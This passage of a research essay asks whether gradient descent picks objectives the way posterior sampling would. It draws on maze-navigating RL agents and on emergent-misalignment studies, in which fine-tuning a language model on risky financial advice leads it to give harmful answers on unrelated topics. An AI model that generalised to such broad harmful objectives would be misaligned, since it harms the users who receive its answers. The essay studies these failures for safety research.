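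This is probably because of how the agents receive images. Yellow combines the red and green channels, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either one. Given a green line and a yellow gem, an agent that relies on the green channel will follow the line, while one that relies on the red channel will prefer the gem. In a later experiment with a plain black background, an agent's choice between green and red lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. So "colour or shape" only partly describes the objectives that the training data left open.

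Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and looked for unusual behaviour. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. One in 512 is about 9 bits, so a very unlikely objective can still appear in a large set of runs. An objective with 0.1% of the posterior probability would appear in a set of 512 posterior samples about 40% of the time, so an outlier like this isn't by itself evidence against posterior sampling. The random seed also determined the training mazes, so these agents didn't all have the same posterior.

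Reinforcement learning creates another problem for predictions based on prior mass. An agent's actions affect which situations it sees and which rewards it receives, so its early behaviour changes its later training data. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post expected this to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety. The posterior is defined for a fixed training set $S$, but two agents that explore differently collect different training sets. Even exact sampling from each set's posterior could then produce different objectives.

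### Language models

The closest experiments on language models study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it give harmful answers in many others. The fine-tuning data fit both a narrow objective, such as giving risky financial advice, and a broad one, such as giving harmful answers in general.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether a different training path could lead to the narrow objective. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using 29 learning-rate schedules that included smooth decay, restarts and cycles. They found no run that was meaningfully better aligned on unrelated questions at an equal or lower training loss. Apparent differences between runs shrank as the team collected more answers.

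This is modest evidence of low path dependence for one model and one dataset. All the runs started from the same model and trained only a small set of added weights, and Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may all have reached the same minimum. The experiment also can't show why the runs learned the broad objective. It might take up more volume near the starting model, or gradient descent might reach it more easily.

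Measurements of the learned behaviour can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of differences in response length between the datasets. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that longer evaluation prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment. In a study of path dependence, a change in format could therefore look like a change in objective.

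### Why test accuracy is a poor guide to objectives

Most comparisons between training and sampling use test data from the same source as the training data. If two objectives $A$ and $B$ agree on all such data, they have the same test accuracy, and under Mingard and colleagues' definition they are the same function. Training and sampling could then produce that function equally often even if training always returned $A$ and sampling always returned $B$.

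Two objectives that rarely disagree are hard to tell apart by testing. If they differ on one test input in 10,000, their accuracies differ by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a set of 100 test inputs has only about a 1% chance of including one on which they differ.

A gap in accuracy doesn't show that trained and sampled networks have different objectives either. The sampled binary networks of Pakman and colleagues were less accurate than the trained ones, but they might have had the same objective and made more mistakes. A better experiment would add ambiguous inputs to the test set, such as Scimeca and colleagues' mixed cues or the improperly nested brackets, and compare how often trained and sampled networks follow each rule.

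### Predictions that hold either way

Some predictions hold whether or not gradient descent samples from the posterior. Training data that contradict an objective count against it either way, because Guess and Check rejects every function that doesn't fit the data, and the mismatch gives gradient descent an error to reduce. According to a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, randomizing the coin's position in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to fix the problem in the coin game. Adding such cases works only if the trained system fits them, and other rules that also fit them remain possible.

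The architecture also limits both methods, because an objective that the network can't express has no prior mass and no optimizer can reach it. Milder effects of architecture are useful for prediction too, even when their cause is unclear. Every LSTM that Li and colleagues trained on the bracket task classified more than 60% of the ambiguous strings by the nesting rule, while many transformers classified none of them that way. A new LSTM trained the same way would probably lean towards nesting, whether because of its prior or its training path.

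Symmetry gives the most precise prediction. On a black background, swapping the red and green channels leaves a yellow line unchanged. If the rest of the image and the random starting weights also treat the channels alike, relying on red and relying on green have equal prior mass. Ordinary optimizers treat the channels alike too, so both objectives should be equally common under gradient descent and random weight sampling. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a roughly even split between agents that preferred red lines and those that preferred green. The agents that preferred red navigated somewhat less well, possibly because the colours of the walls or the agent broke the symmetry.
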